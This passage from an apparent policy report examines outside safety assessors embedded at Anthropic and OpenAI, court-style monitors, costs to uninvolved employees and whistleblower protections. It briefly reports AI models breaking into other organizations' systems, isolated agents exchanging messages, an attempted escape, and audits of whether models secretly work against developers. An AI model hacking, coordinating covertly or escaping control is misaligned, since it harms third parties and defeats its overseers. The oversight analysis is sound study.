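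METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very unsure of this number and thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so readers can't check the estimate properly.

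Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would show competitors how to go faster and so increase the danger. This is a reasonable argument against telling the public, but a much weaker one against telling a regulator who could keep the information secret, and a monitor normally reports to someone in that position.

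The access did let METR disagree with Anthropic from an informed position. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold for AI that automates research. An outsider reading only the public risk report would have had trouble making that judgment.

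### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, the day California sued, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the safety or inner workings of AI models. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms at length on his blog, thezvi.

Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. It will assess whether a model could secretly work against its developers and whether OpenAI would notice. The assessment covers four claims: that training didn't reward such behavior, that models don't show it even in demanding tests, that no model has tried it during internal use, and that a model's reasoning would reveal it. For the first stage, Apollo gets selected models (some unreleased), relevant training data, monitoring systems, records of flagged behavior and conversations with researchers.

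Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the redactions weaken its case. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

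METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a stage of training in which a model improves through trial and error. It can test versions of the model saved during the run, read records of what the model did and examine the alerts. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI have only provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would examine OpenAI's monitoring.

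Transluce has six weeks to judge whether OpenAI's tests of how its models behave after training are good and broad enough. It will see selected models, the tests and their results, but can't tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce and OpenAI plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results affect decisions to release models.

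Goodfire's researchers will examine the internal workings of models during training to help OpenAI monitor runs and fix problems. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some lessons. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than an independent assessment. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

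Together, the four will see evidence relevant to several safety decisions. METR's alerts and saved models could show that OpenAI had reason to stop a run, and Apollo will study internal use. But only Transluce's planned second stage explicitly covers how OpenAI makes decisions, and those decisions are about releases. None of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which Mowshowitz considers the main purpose of an embedded evaluator.

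### Do the assessors have an employee's access?

Critics say OpenAI hasn't kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). Apollo may speak freely only with employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

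Mother Jones, a magazine whose parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, insecure or a threat to trade secrets.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made the same complaint. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning. The published terms support the researchers on the main point, though former employees in a dispute with the company may judge it harshly.

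OpenAI told NPR that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

That may be true of the models, but technical access that is excellent for finding out what a model does can be poor for finding out what managers did about it. On June 27, the responders' advice not to stop the evaluation could well have passed through an internal chat before anyone wrote a formal record. An assessor who sees only the model's behavior might conclude that the run was dangerous without learning that someone had said so and lost the argument.

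OpenAI has a legitimate reason for caution, since an assessor could carry secrets to a competitor. Anthropic faces the same risk but gave METR broader access by naming a few kinds of information that stay off limits, while OpenAI has mostly listed what each assessor may see.

### How the terms compare with a monitor's

The main differences concern control and what happens after the assessor reports a problem.

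| | Corporate monitor | METR's team at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects? | Usually the company proposes and an authority approves | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays? | The company | METR's standard policy is to refuse payment | METR refuses payment; OpenAI's 2025 rules allow it to pay assessors |
| Who controls access? | The order sets it, and an authority or judge settles disputes | Anthropic, with exclusions announced in advance | OpenAI, separately for each assessor |
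| Who receives the report? | The company and the authority | The public, after limited redactions | OpenAI, and the public after redactions |
| Who must act on it? | The company must respond, and the authority may be able to enforce | Nobody | Nobody |

Few organizations can evaluate a frontier model, so a court that wanted a qualified monitor might well choose METR too. A lottery like the one in Gujarat would be difficult with so few candidates. The advantage of a court appointment is that the developer couldn't later replace METR with someone more agreeable.

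METR has fewer financial conflicts of interest than most monitors, but other outside assessors may not. OpenAI described its approach to outside testing in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). According to a summary by the marketing company Stan Ventures, OpenAI's rules allow assessors to be paid in money or subsidized computing power, but the amount never depends on how favorable the results are. This removes the most direct incentive to report favorable results, but assessors can still hope that doing so will win them another contract.

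Embedded assessors can go into more technical depth than the monitors planned for Boeing or imposed on Apple, since METR can test OpenAI's models directly. But an AI developer can narrow the assessors' work by leaving a question out of the agreement, whereas Apple had to go to court to narrow its monitor's work.

Publication is another strength, because monitors' reports often stay confidential. METR disagreed publicly with Anthropic about the warning threshold, so customers, legislators and other researchers can ask about the disagreement. An authority that received the unredacted evidence could do more with it, if its staff understood it.

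The last row matters most for a safety decision. A monitor usually can't stop work either, but a company that ignores one risks a dispute with prosecutors or a judge. If METR finds dangerous behavior in OpenAI's largest training run, it can tell OpenAI and later publish its findings, subject to redactions. OpenAI's managers would still decide whether to continue the run. They might well stop it, as they stopped others in August and September, but METR's agreement wouldn't require them to.

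## Jobs, pay and careers of employees who were not involved

After a serious violation, employees who had no part in it can lose pay, jobs or good prospects elsewhere. The violation itself causes some of this harm, for example when a company hires people because of falsely reported profits and then has to lay them off. Bad publicity adds to it, because customers and other employers think less of the company. An order can do further harm by closing a division, limiting growth or stopping a project.

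Most studies compare employees of companies that broke the law with employees of similar companies that didn't, so they measure the harm from a court order together with all the other harm from the violation. Suppose an engineer would have earned $200,000 without the violation. The damage to the business reduces her pay to $190,000, bad publicity reduces it to $184,000, and a court order reduces it to $182,000. These studies would measure her loss as $18,000, but a judge deciding whether to issue the order should count only the $2,000 caused by the order.

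### Accounting fraud and the people on the payroll

The best evidence on ordinary employees comes from research on accounting fraud. Choi and Gipper (2019), in *Fraudulent Financial Reporting and the Consequences for Employees*, combined US Census records with enforcement actions by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They followed about 414,000 people who worked at roughly 200 companies before the fraud began, and compared them with people at similar companies in the same industry. Employees of the fraudulent companies earned about 9% less on average during and after the fraud, and left their jobs at a 12% higher rate.

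Census records don't show who took part in the fraud. Choi and Gipper assume the lowest-paid 90% of employees were probably uninvolved, because executives usually commit this kind of fraud. That seems right for nearly all of them, although a few junior accountants may have known. These employees earned 8% to 13% less in the years after the fraud, while the best-paid 10% had no statistically significant loss. This contrast is uncertain, because Choi and Gipper found a loss of about 16% for the best-paid employees when they compared them with others across the whole industry instead of within the same county.

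Employees began losing money before any authority could have imposed an order. Their pay fell by 6% to 8% as the fraud started, and the average yearly loss was only one or two percentage points larger after it ended. The companies seem to have replaced experienced staff with cheaper new ones to show growth without raising their wage bill. Employment grew by 19% in the first year of the fraud, about nine points more than at the comparison companies. After the fraud ended, growth was three to five points a year lower than theirs for several years. Many of the later layoffs would probably have happened even without an order, because the companies had hired people for business that didn't exist.

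Employees of companies that went bankrupt within three years of the fraud earned 17% to 27% less afterward, while employees of the other companies earned 6% to 12% less. Bankruptcy also lowers employees' earnings when there has been no fraud. *Employee Costs of Corporate Bankruptcy* (Graham, Kim and colleagues, 2019) found that earnings fall by 10% in the year a company files.

Yearly losses were also larger where few other local employers were in the same industry, and most were above 13%. Where there were many such employers, the losses were smaller and could have been due to chance. WorldCom, a telecommunications company that admitted to a $4 billion accounting scandal in 2002, had its headquarters in Clinton, Mississippi, where there was little other telecommunications work. *The Trickle-Down Tragedy of Corporate Fraud* (Walsh, 2021) reports that nearly 30,000 WorldCom employees lost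 their jobs, 17,000 of them in one day.

Walsh also describes a later version of Choi and Gipper's study, in which employees lost an average of 50% of their cumulative earnings over a decade. The Census Bureau's abstract of *Fraudulent Financial Reporting and the Consequences for Employees* puts the loss at "about 50% of cumulative annual wages", which probably means that the yearly losses add up to half of one year's pay. For someone earning $60,000 a year, that would be $30,000. Half of ten years' pay would be $300,000, while a loss of 9% a year for ten years would total only $54,000.

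Neither version can isolate the effect of an order, because the SEC had taken action against every fraudulent company in the sample. Choi and Gipper also warn that the SEC may pursue the cases in which employees suffered most, which would make the average loss in the sample larger than the average for all fraud.

### A scandal on the résumé

Employees can lose pay even if they leave before a violation becomes public. Choi and Gipper found that employees who left a company in the first year of its fraud later earned less than people who left comparison companies at the same time. Other employers may have held the fraud against these employees, or they may simply have found worse jobs.

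Groysberg, Lin and Serafeim (2017), in *Does Financial Misconduct Affect the Future Compensation of Alumni Managers?*, used a search firm's records on 2,034 executives who changed jobs. Some had once worked for a company that later committed financial misconduct, but they had left before it began, and no authority had implicated them. These executives were paid less in their new jobs than others with similar previous pay and roles. Choi and Gipper put the difference at 4% to 6%, and InvestmentNews' *Your pay could suffer in the wake of your company's corporate scandal* puts it at 10% for financial executives. The difference was also larger for people who had held senior posts and for more recent scandals.

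An order could hardly have caused this directly, because the executives no longer worked at the company. At most, it could have drawn more attention to the scandal.

Groysberg and colleagues suggest a reason employers pay less even when they know a candidate is innocent. Suppose an executive is worth $300,000 a year. A company checks her background and learns that she wasn't involved in the misconduct, but other employers haven't checked and would offer her only $280,000. The company can hire her for slightly more than $280,000 and keep most of the difference. She could get a higher salary if other employers also saw the evidence of her innocence.

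### When the business is sound but the name is bad

Publicity can have a very different effect on people who still work at the company. *Firm Reputation and the Labor Market* (2019) uses data from Glassdoor, a website where people look for jobs and report their pay. It excludes accounting fraud and product recalls so that news about a company's finances would not explain the results. After a scandal, people who had clicked on a job at a similar company became about 12% less likely to click on one at the company in the news.

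Average pay at the companies in the news then rose by 2.7%. Employees with advanced degrees earned 12% to 14% more than their peers elsewhere, while those without a college degree got no clear increase, probably because the companies had to pay more to keep and attract people with other options. These results come from an early draft that covers few scandals and uses incomplete search data, so the exact numbers may be inaccurate. They also cover only base salaries, so an employee who got a raise could still have lost more on her shares.

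This finding is compatible with Choi and Gipper's, because a company that has faked its profits often has to shrink, while one with a sound business and a bad reputation still needs staff.

The business professors Mark DesJardine and Forrest Briscoe studied 735 large American companies from 2013 to 2020. They found that after regulators penalized a company, more employees at every level left voluntarily, often for competitors with cleaner records, according to Tuck School of Business' *Corporate Scandals Increase Employee Turnover, Study Finds*. The effect was modest. Violations amounting to 5% of annual revenue raised turnover by 3.93%, so a company that normally loses 1,000 people a year would lose about 39 more. Employees who move to better jobs are also not harmed in the way that employees who lose their jobs are.

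Employees who stay may be less happy. Makridis and Zhou, in *Firm Reputation Following Financial Misconduct*, found that employee satisfaction fell after the announcement of misconduct, especially among people with less education and shorter tenure. They list several possible causes, including lower pay and a higher risk of layoffs.

### Arthur Andersen and the companies that survived

Prosecutors have long worried about a more extreme case, in which a criminal charge closes the whole company. Their standard example is Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron and destroyed documents about it. *Andersen's Fall From Grace* (Brickey, 2003) recounts that prosecutors charged the firm with one count of obstruction of justice after plea negotiations broke down. A jury convicted it in June 2002, which meant it could no longer audit public companies, and thousands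 of people lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, too late to save the firm.

Almost all of those people were probably uninvolved. Prosecutors charged only one individual over the documents, the partner in charge of the Enron work. According to *Indicting Corporations Revisited*, the prosecution did not suggest at trial that all, or even a significant part, of the firm's management was corrupt.

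It is harder to say how many job losses the prosecution itself caused. Andersen had a history of serious trouble with regulators and had just failed to prevent an enormous fraud at a client, so some of its other clients would presumably have left even without the charges. But the conviction directly prevented it from auditing public companies, and no accounting firm of that kind could have survived that.

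Many of Arthur Andersen's partners recovered professionally. JD Supra's *The Destruction Of Arthur Andersen And The Use Of DPAs* notes that former partners went on to hold leadership positions at all four of the largest accounting firms. Andersen's clients still needed auditors, so competitors had reason to hire the partners who knew those clients. The partners' success is weak evidence of how junior and administrative staff fared.

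The story strongly influenced prosecutors. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability* argues that defense lawyers repeated it for years to discourage the government from convicting companies. Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, checked whether convictions usually have such consequences. He found 51 publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, 36 were still in business and unchanged, 11 had merged or found a buyer on favorable terms, and 4 had failed for reasons unrelated to their convictions.

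This is good evidence that a conviction seldom destroys a public company, but it doesn't rule out a small risk. If 5% of convictions destroyed the company, a sample of 51 would still include no such case about 7% of the time. Prosecutors may also have spared the most fragile companies by offering them deferred prosecution agreements. Andersen was a partnership, so it wouldn't have counted in Markoff's sample. Markoff accepts that a conviction can threaten some companies' core business, and he would keep deferred prosecution for them.

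Markoff counted companies that survived, so a company that laid off a third of its staff could still be among the 36 he counted. No published study appears to have measured employment at companies that received a monitor or a deferred prosecution agreement instead of a conviction, so it is not known how many jobs these measures save.

Outside monitors, court orders and board changes can lead to job losses among employees who were not involved in the violations. KPMG survived under its 2005 agreement with prosecutors but had to close its private tax practice, and some of the people who worked there may have done nothing wrong. A limit on growth, like the one imposed on Wells Fargo, could prevent hiring. Orders can also create jobs, as when Judge Alsup made PG&E employ its own tree inspectors.

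Research on layoffs gives an idea of what is at stake for someone whose job an order eliminates. Hamdi, Kalda and Pal (2023), in *External Labor Market Punishment in Finance*, used records from more than 5,000 American employers and found that people laid off through no fault of their own lost 28% of their income. Four years later they were still 23% behind. If an order led a company with 5,000 employees to lay off 200, the average loss across the original staff would be only 1.1%:

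200 ÷ 5,000 × 28% = 1.1%.

An average that small could make the order look harmless, although 200 people would have lost more than a quarter of their income.

### Punishment, side effect or fair share

Collective punishment means making people suffer for what other members of their group did. One way to tell whether an order does this is to ask whether it would still work if the uninvolved employees lost nothing. An order to stop a dangerous test protects the public just as well if every engineer on the project keeps her full salary, so it does not rely on engineers losing pay. But an order canceling everyone's bonus so that colleagues would police one another would depend on hurting people who had done nothing wrong, and the objection to collective punishment would fully apply.

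Andersen is a harder case, because prosecutors did intend to punish the firm. *Arthur Andersen and the capital punishment debate* concludes that the firm's "death penalty" was justified. But even if the firm deserved to close, an auditor who had never worked on Enron's accounts did not deserve to lose her job. Her job loss is defensible only as a side effect of something necessary.

That defense depends on how necessary the measure was. If a court could protect the public equally well by stopping one team's tests, it can't call the layoffs from a company-wide shutdown unavoidable. The court could also require the company to keep paying the people whose work it has stopped. But if no measure less harmful to employees would protect the public, sparing them may only move the harm to other uninvolved people, such as the passengers on Boeing's planes and the people living near PG&E's power lines,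 whose lives were at risk.

The harm to people's later careers is harder for a court to control, because other employers don't reliably distinguish the innocent from the guilty. Hamdi and colleagues found that finance employees dismissed for misconduct later earned roughly 3% to 9% more than similar colleagues laid off without fault, while those dismissed for misconduct in other industries earned 4% to 8% less. A court could help by having the monitor publish which teams took part in the violation. If Groysberg's explanation is right, this would raise the pay of employees on other teams, because a new employer could no longer profit from being the only one to know that a candidate was innocent.

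Evidence from accounting fraud mostly goes against the view that employees share in a company's gains from taking risks and should therefore share in the losses, as shareholders do. In Choi and Gipper's study, existing employees earned less even during the fraud. There is weak evidence that people hired during the fraud earned about 8% more in their first year, but they later fell behind too. Nor had these employees knowingly accepted the risk. Choi told Walsh that most have no idea of it until the day they lose their jobs. The argument for sharing losses is more convincing for well-informed employees who own shares, and AI developers have many of them.

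### Engineers with shares and other offers

No published study appears to have measured how these measures affect uninvolved employees at an AI developer, so any estimate must be inferred from other industries. Employees who own shares probably lose more. Choi and Gipper cite research showing that companies lose about 29% of their share value when a fraud comes out. Expected legal penalties account for 12% of that loss and damage to reputation for the other 88%. An employee with $1 million in shares would therefore lose $290,000, only about $35,000 of it from the penalties. An order that stopped a developer from training new models could cost the employee much more than a fine would, because investors value these companies mainly for what they may build later.

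Stock options would make her position riskier. Suppose she can buy shares at $80 when they are worth $100. If the price falls 29% to $71, a colleague who owns shares outright still has most of his money, but her options are worthless unless the price recovers.

When an AI developer's shares lose value, employees who objected to rushing lose as much per share as those who wanted to rush. A safety engineer who argued for stopping a test may own as many shares as the manager who overruled her. It seems fair for both of them to bear some of this loss, since they would have profited if a rushed release had succeeded.

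Scarce skills should protect salaries much better. If AI researchers resemble the employees with advanced degrees in the Glassdoor data, a developer in trouble would have to pay them more to stay. Many of them also live near several competing developers, and Choi and Gipper found the smallest losses in places like that. The protection would weaken if a court stopped work at several developers at once, because their researchers would all be looking for jobs at the same time.

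Easy moves between developers can reduce safety, because a researcher who leaves a developer under an order for one without an order takes her skills to a place with less supervision. *Talent loss adds hidden cost to corporate misconduct* (2026) reports that departures rise faster when penalties span several states or come close together, and OpenAI could face both if the state lawsuits succeed. However, its employees may not find many competitors with a clean record, since models from Anthropic and Meta have also broken into other organizations' systems. A job at OpenAI could therefore hurt an employee's reputation less than it would if OpenAI were the only company disgraced.

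Any stigma would probably fall most heavily on people whose work was close to the violation. Groysberg and colleagues found the largest penalties among finance executives after financial misconduct. The equivalent employees at an AI developer would be those who run tests and secure the computers, including some who had tried to prevent an escape. But their experience might make them unusually valuable to other developers, and it isn't clear which effect would be stronger.

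The employees with the least protection are likely to be recruiters, office staff and others whose skills are easier to replace. They generally own fewer shares, so they lose less when the share price falls, but they also gained less from the risks the company took. If an order slowed a developer's growth, the company might well cut their jobs before researchers' jobs. Requiring the company to keep paying people whose work the order had stopped would help some of them, but not contractors employed by another firm unless the order covered them too.

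## How imposed oversight changes daily work and the reporting of safety concerns

Most employees of a company under an order keep their jobs, but their work changes. Warning someone about a dangerous test may also become safer or riskier for them. The effect on warnings matters more to the public than the changes to daily work, because monitors learn much of what they know from employees.

### Interviews, records and approvals

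For engineers, the first effect of an investigation is often a document hold, an instruction from company lawyers not to delete anything relevant. In August 2026, the Alabama Attorney General's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) told OpenAI to preserve any document that might be relevant to the Hugging Face attack and related tests. The definition included text messages, meeting notes and every draft, so an engineer who revised an incident report five times would have to keep all five versions. Fifteen states had already warned OpenAI that a court could penalize it for losing records, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*.

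If an order follows, the monitor will want to interview staff, and might ask an engineer how she handled the last alert, whom she told and whether she could have stopped the run herself. The interview may take an hour, but she could spend much longer searching old messages and preparing with lawyers. She will probably also have to take a training course and confirm that she finished it.

New approval requirements change daily work more permanently. Facebook's staff, for example, must write a privacy review before they launch a feature. An engineer at an AI developer might need a second signature to resume a run, which would slow her down but also protect her if her manager wanted to resume too soon.

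Personal certifications carry more risk for a junior engineer. If executives rely on their staff's assurances when they certify safeguards, as Facebook's may, she can end up vouching for a system she doesn't control. Twitter's engineers reportedly faced something similar. A fair certification covers only what the signer did or saw. For example, she can honestly sign "I triggered a false alarm on March 3 and the run stopped within a minute", but she can't know that the whole test environment is secure.

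Companies sometimes reorganize people's work without being ordered to. In August 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some of them presumably had to drop projects they cared about and learn an unfamiliar specialty, although they had done nothing wrong. Because the move was voluntary, Anthropic can reverse it when customers ask for new features. A court could prevent that by setting a minimum staffing level, as Judge Alsup did for PG&E's tree inspectors.

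### Whose lawyer is in the room

Company lawyers usually question employees before a monitor does, and those lawyers represent the company. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege can keep such conversations confidential. But the privilege belongs to the company, which can give prosecutors a record of the interview even if the employee objects. Careful lawyers explain this at the start, in an "Upjohn warning".

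Suppose an engineer tells the company's lawyer that she saw agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanging messages and assumed somebody else had checked. The company might use her answer to improve its alerts or show it to prosecutors as proof that the mistake was hers. Under Galeotti's policy, a company that disciplines the people involved has a better chance of avoiding a monitor, so its interests can conflict with hers.

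An employee has few good ways to avoid an interview with her company's lawyers. A private employer can usually fire her for refusing to cooperate, and lying can be a crime if she knows the lawyers will pass her answers to the government. In 2004, former executives of the software company Computer Associates pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice after misleading the company's lawyers.

Attorney-client privilege protects an employee's conversation with the company's lawyer, but not the underlying facts. She can still tell an official what she saw on her screen, even if she can't repeat what the lawyer asked about it.

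She can also hire her own lawyer, though this is expensive. KPMG traditionally paid its employees' legal fees, but it limited and then cut off payments to people facing charges while it was trying to avoid its own indictment. Federal courts found that prosecutors had pressured the firm into this and violated the employees' right to counsel. A judge dismissed the charges against 13 of them. The ruling limits what prosecutors can do, but it doesn't require every company to pay for its employees' lawyers.

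The monitor doesn't represent the engineer either, and he may repeat what she says in his report. At Apple, Judge Cote confirmed that employees could have lawyers present when they met the monitor. A company lawyer in the room can stop the monitor from going beyond his mandate, but the engineer may then hesitate to criticize her boss. An order could let employees meet the monitor without a company representative and make the company pay for a few hours of independent legal advice.

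### Fear of retaliation at Boeing

Boeing shows how hard it can be to persuade employees that they can speak freely. After the two 737 MAX crashes, Congress required the FAA to convene an expert panel, which reviewed surveys, interviewed more than 250 people and reported in February 2024. The panel found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees over safety culture, and many interviewees doubted that they could report a problem without retaliation.

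Some Boeing employees approve parts of a design on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had reorganized their supervision to make retaliation harder. The panel thought this had helped but found that managers could still punish these employees through their pay or furlough ranking. An AI developer's internal safety testers are in a similar position if the managers whose releases they delay also influence their bonuses.

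The panel did much of its work while Boeing was still under its deferred prosecution agreement. The agreement may have had little effect on employees' fear of reporting problems inside the company, because it dealt with deceiving regulators.

Boeing said in the spring of 2024 that reports through its internal Speak Up system had risen by more than 500% compared with the year before, which it took as a sign that employees felt safer reporting problems. But a panel had just blown off one of its planes, so employees may have been more worried, or may have believed for the first time that managers would listen. A monitor could learn more by following a sample of reports to see whether anyone fixed the problem and what happened to the people who raised it.

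Some evidence suggests that a monitor can strengthen a company's existing oversight staff. HSBC accepted a monitor in 2012 under a deferred prosecution agreement over money laundering. In 2015 prosecutors told a court that the monitor had reported senior managers in part of the bank's US business resisting adverse findings by its internal auditors. The monitor gave the auditors an ally whom those managers couldn't outrank. This is one episode, and it doesn't show that the auditors had an easier time after the monitor left.

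### What officers say and what they do

Police officers often say that scrutiny makes them and their colleagues do less. The Pew Research Center surveyed nearly 8,000 American officers in 2016, after several widely publicized killings by police, and published the results in *Behind the Badge* (2017). Of those surveyed, 72% thought officers in their department had become less willing to stop and question suspicious people, and 76% thought colleagues had become more reluctant to use force when it was appropriate.

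Most of these officers didn't work under a consent decree, and they were describing their colleagues' behavior. Their answers fit the sharp falls in police activity that Devi and Fryer found in some cities, but the answers are better evidence about morale than about how monitors affect policing.

*Policing Los Angeles Under a Consent Decree* (Stone, Foglesong and Cole, 2009) found that police stops and arrests both increased under the decree, although many officers said that fear of unfair discipline discouraged their colleagues from taking the initiative. The police chief was pushing for more active policing at the time, which may have outweighed the officers' caution. Their complaints could therefore have been sincere even though stops and arrests rose overall.

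If engineers expect blame for any incident, they may respond to a monitor by avoiding the hardest tests or describing strange events in harmless language. A survey would show whether engineers are afraid, but to find out whether fear has changed their work, the monitor would also have to count the tests and read the engineers' reports on them. The monitor could reduce the fear by recommending that the company not discipline anyone for a mistake they promptly report, except in cases of recklessness or deliberate violation.

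### Fifteen states and one list of names

The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) describes a letter that 15 state attorneys general sent OpenAI on August 3, soon after the Hugging Face attack. They wanted the company to ensure that none of its personnel suffered for protected whistleblowing or for reporting "unlawful or harmful activities". The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* also says the demand covered both unlawful and harmful conduct.

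The word "harmful" matters because an employee may see a dangerous test without knowing of any law against it. But the attorneys general's letter to OpenAI wasn't an order and couldn't create new employment rights. An employee whom OpenAI punished for reporting a dangerous but lawful test would still need a statute or contract to protect her.

Alabama, which had signed the letter, issued its subpoena on August 20. The state demanded the identity of everyone involved in the attack or in the testing that led to it. It also demanded the identity of every employee, officer or agent who had raised "any concern or complaint" about the safety or security of any model testing, with all related documents. The Next Web pointed out that this second demand had no date limit and wasn't confined to the hacking tests.

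Alabama demanded contact details for each person, including a home or business address, a phone number and an email address. It made no exception for people who had complained in confidence. OpenAI could withhold legally privileged material, but it would have to list each withheld document with its author, its recipients and a short description.

Alabama Attorney General (2026) presented the subpoena as part of an investigation into OpenAI's lack of oversight and safeguards. The state had good reasons to want the names. With them, investigators could speak to witnesses directly instead of relying on the company's summary, find out whether managers had ignored warnings, and check what later happened to the people who gave those warnings.

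Suppose 40 people raised concerns and eight of them left the company within a year, compared with 10% of their colleagues. At their colleagues' rate, four of the 40 would leave on average, and eight or more would leave by chance about 4% of the time. That would justify a closer look, but it wouldn't prove retaliation, since people worried about safety may be more likely to quit anyway.

The danger is that OpenAI would have to compile the list. Someone at the company would need to find everyone who had complained, including people whose names only one trusted colleague knew. An employee who heard about the subpoena might reasonably keep her next concern to herself, even if Alabama meant to protect her. The wording was also broad enough to include an engineer who had filed a routine security ticket, so the few important names could be hard to find among thousands attached to trivial reports.

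Alabama could reduce this risk by first asking for the complaints without names, then inviting the people who wrote the important ones to contact the state through an independent lawyer. A monitor could do the same. The state would learn the names more slowly, and some witnesses might never come forward, but fewer people would have to worry about their managers seeing a list of names.

California's attorney general later sued OpenAI over the tests and blamed its culture, alleging that the company put growth and fast development ahead of safety and broke its own internal policies. The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). A judge could forbid retaliation against people who speak to the state and punish a specific breach, but can't easily order a company to improve its culture.

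### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and denied punishing them for raising concerns. The researchers said the company's reasons were pretexts.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected three researchers of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set messages on the app Signal to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called all three into meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

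Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR but gave no details and never put it in writing, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Talking to METR had been part of his job during the Hugging Face investigation. Wang said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for her work and couldn't get the IT department to remove her access afterward.

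OpenAI replied that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also shared a memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* adds that the company spoke of a "pattern of misconduct" without giving public details.

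An outsider can't tell who is right. OpenAI has secrets to protect, and a safety researcher can leak them like anyone else. The company may also have a legitimate reason not to publish evidence from a personnel investigation. But the researchers can hardly answer accusations that they say nobody has explained to them. A monitor with access to the investigation file could check whether OpenAI had fired other people for similar conduct, and report the result without revealing the secrets.

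Whichever account is true, other employees may become more cautious because they don't know exactly what the three did wrong. Wang worried that staff would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 20 House Democrats asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI.

OpenAI's list of staff approved to speak freely with Apollo gives those people some certainty, but gives everyone else reason to stay quiet. Anthropic's short list of restricted topics is easier for an employee to use. She can check it before talking with METR, and a manager would have trouble claiming afterward that an ordinary discussion of an alert was forbidden.

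### What SB 53 protects

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and gives some employees legal protection. It also made developers' published safety commitments legally binding, as Fortune (2026) noted when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own commitments.

As enacted, SB 53 bars a frontier developer from retaliating against a covered employee who makes a protected report, or from using a contract or policy to prevent one. The employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, her manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. To be protected, she must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

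Under the law, once an employee shows in court that her safety report probably contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. If she wins, the court can order the developer to pay her legal fees.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously. They must update the employee who made the report every month on their investigation and response. They must also share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any who are accused of wrongdoing. A warning could then reach senior leaders even if a manager wanted to suppress it.

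The first gap is that the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and not contractors. That probably includes an employee who runs tests of dangerous hacking skills, but it may not include an engineer who maintains the servers and happens to notice agents exchanging messages.

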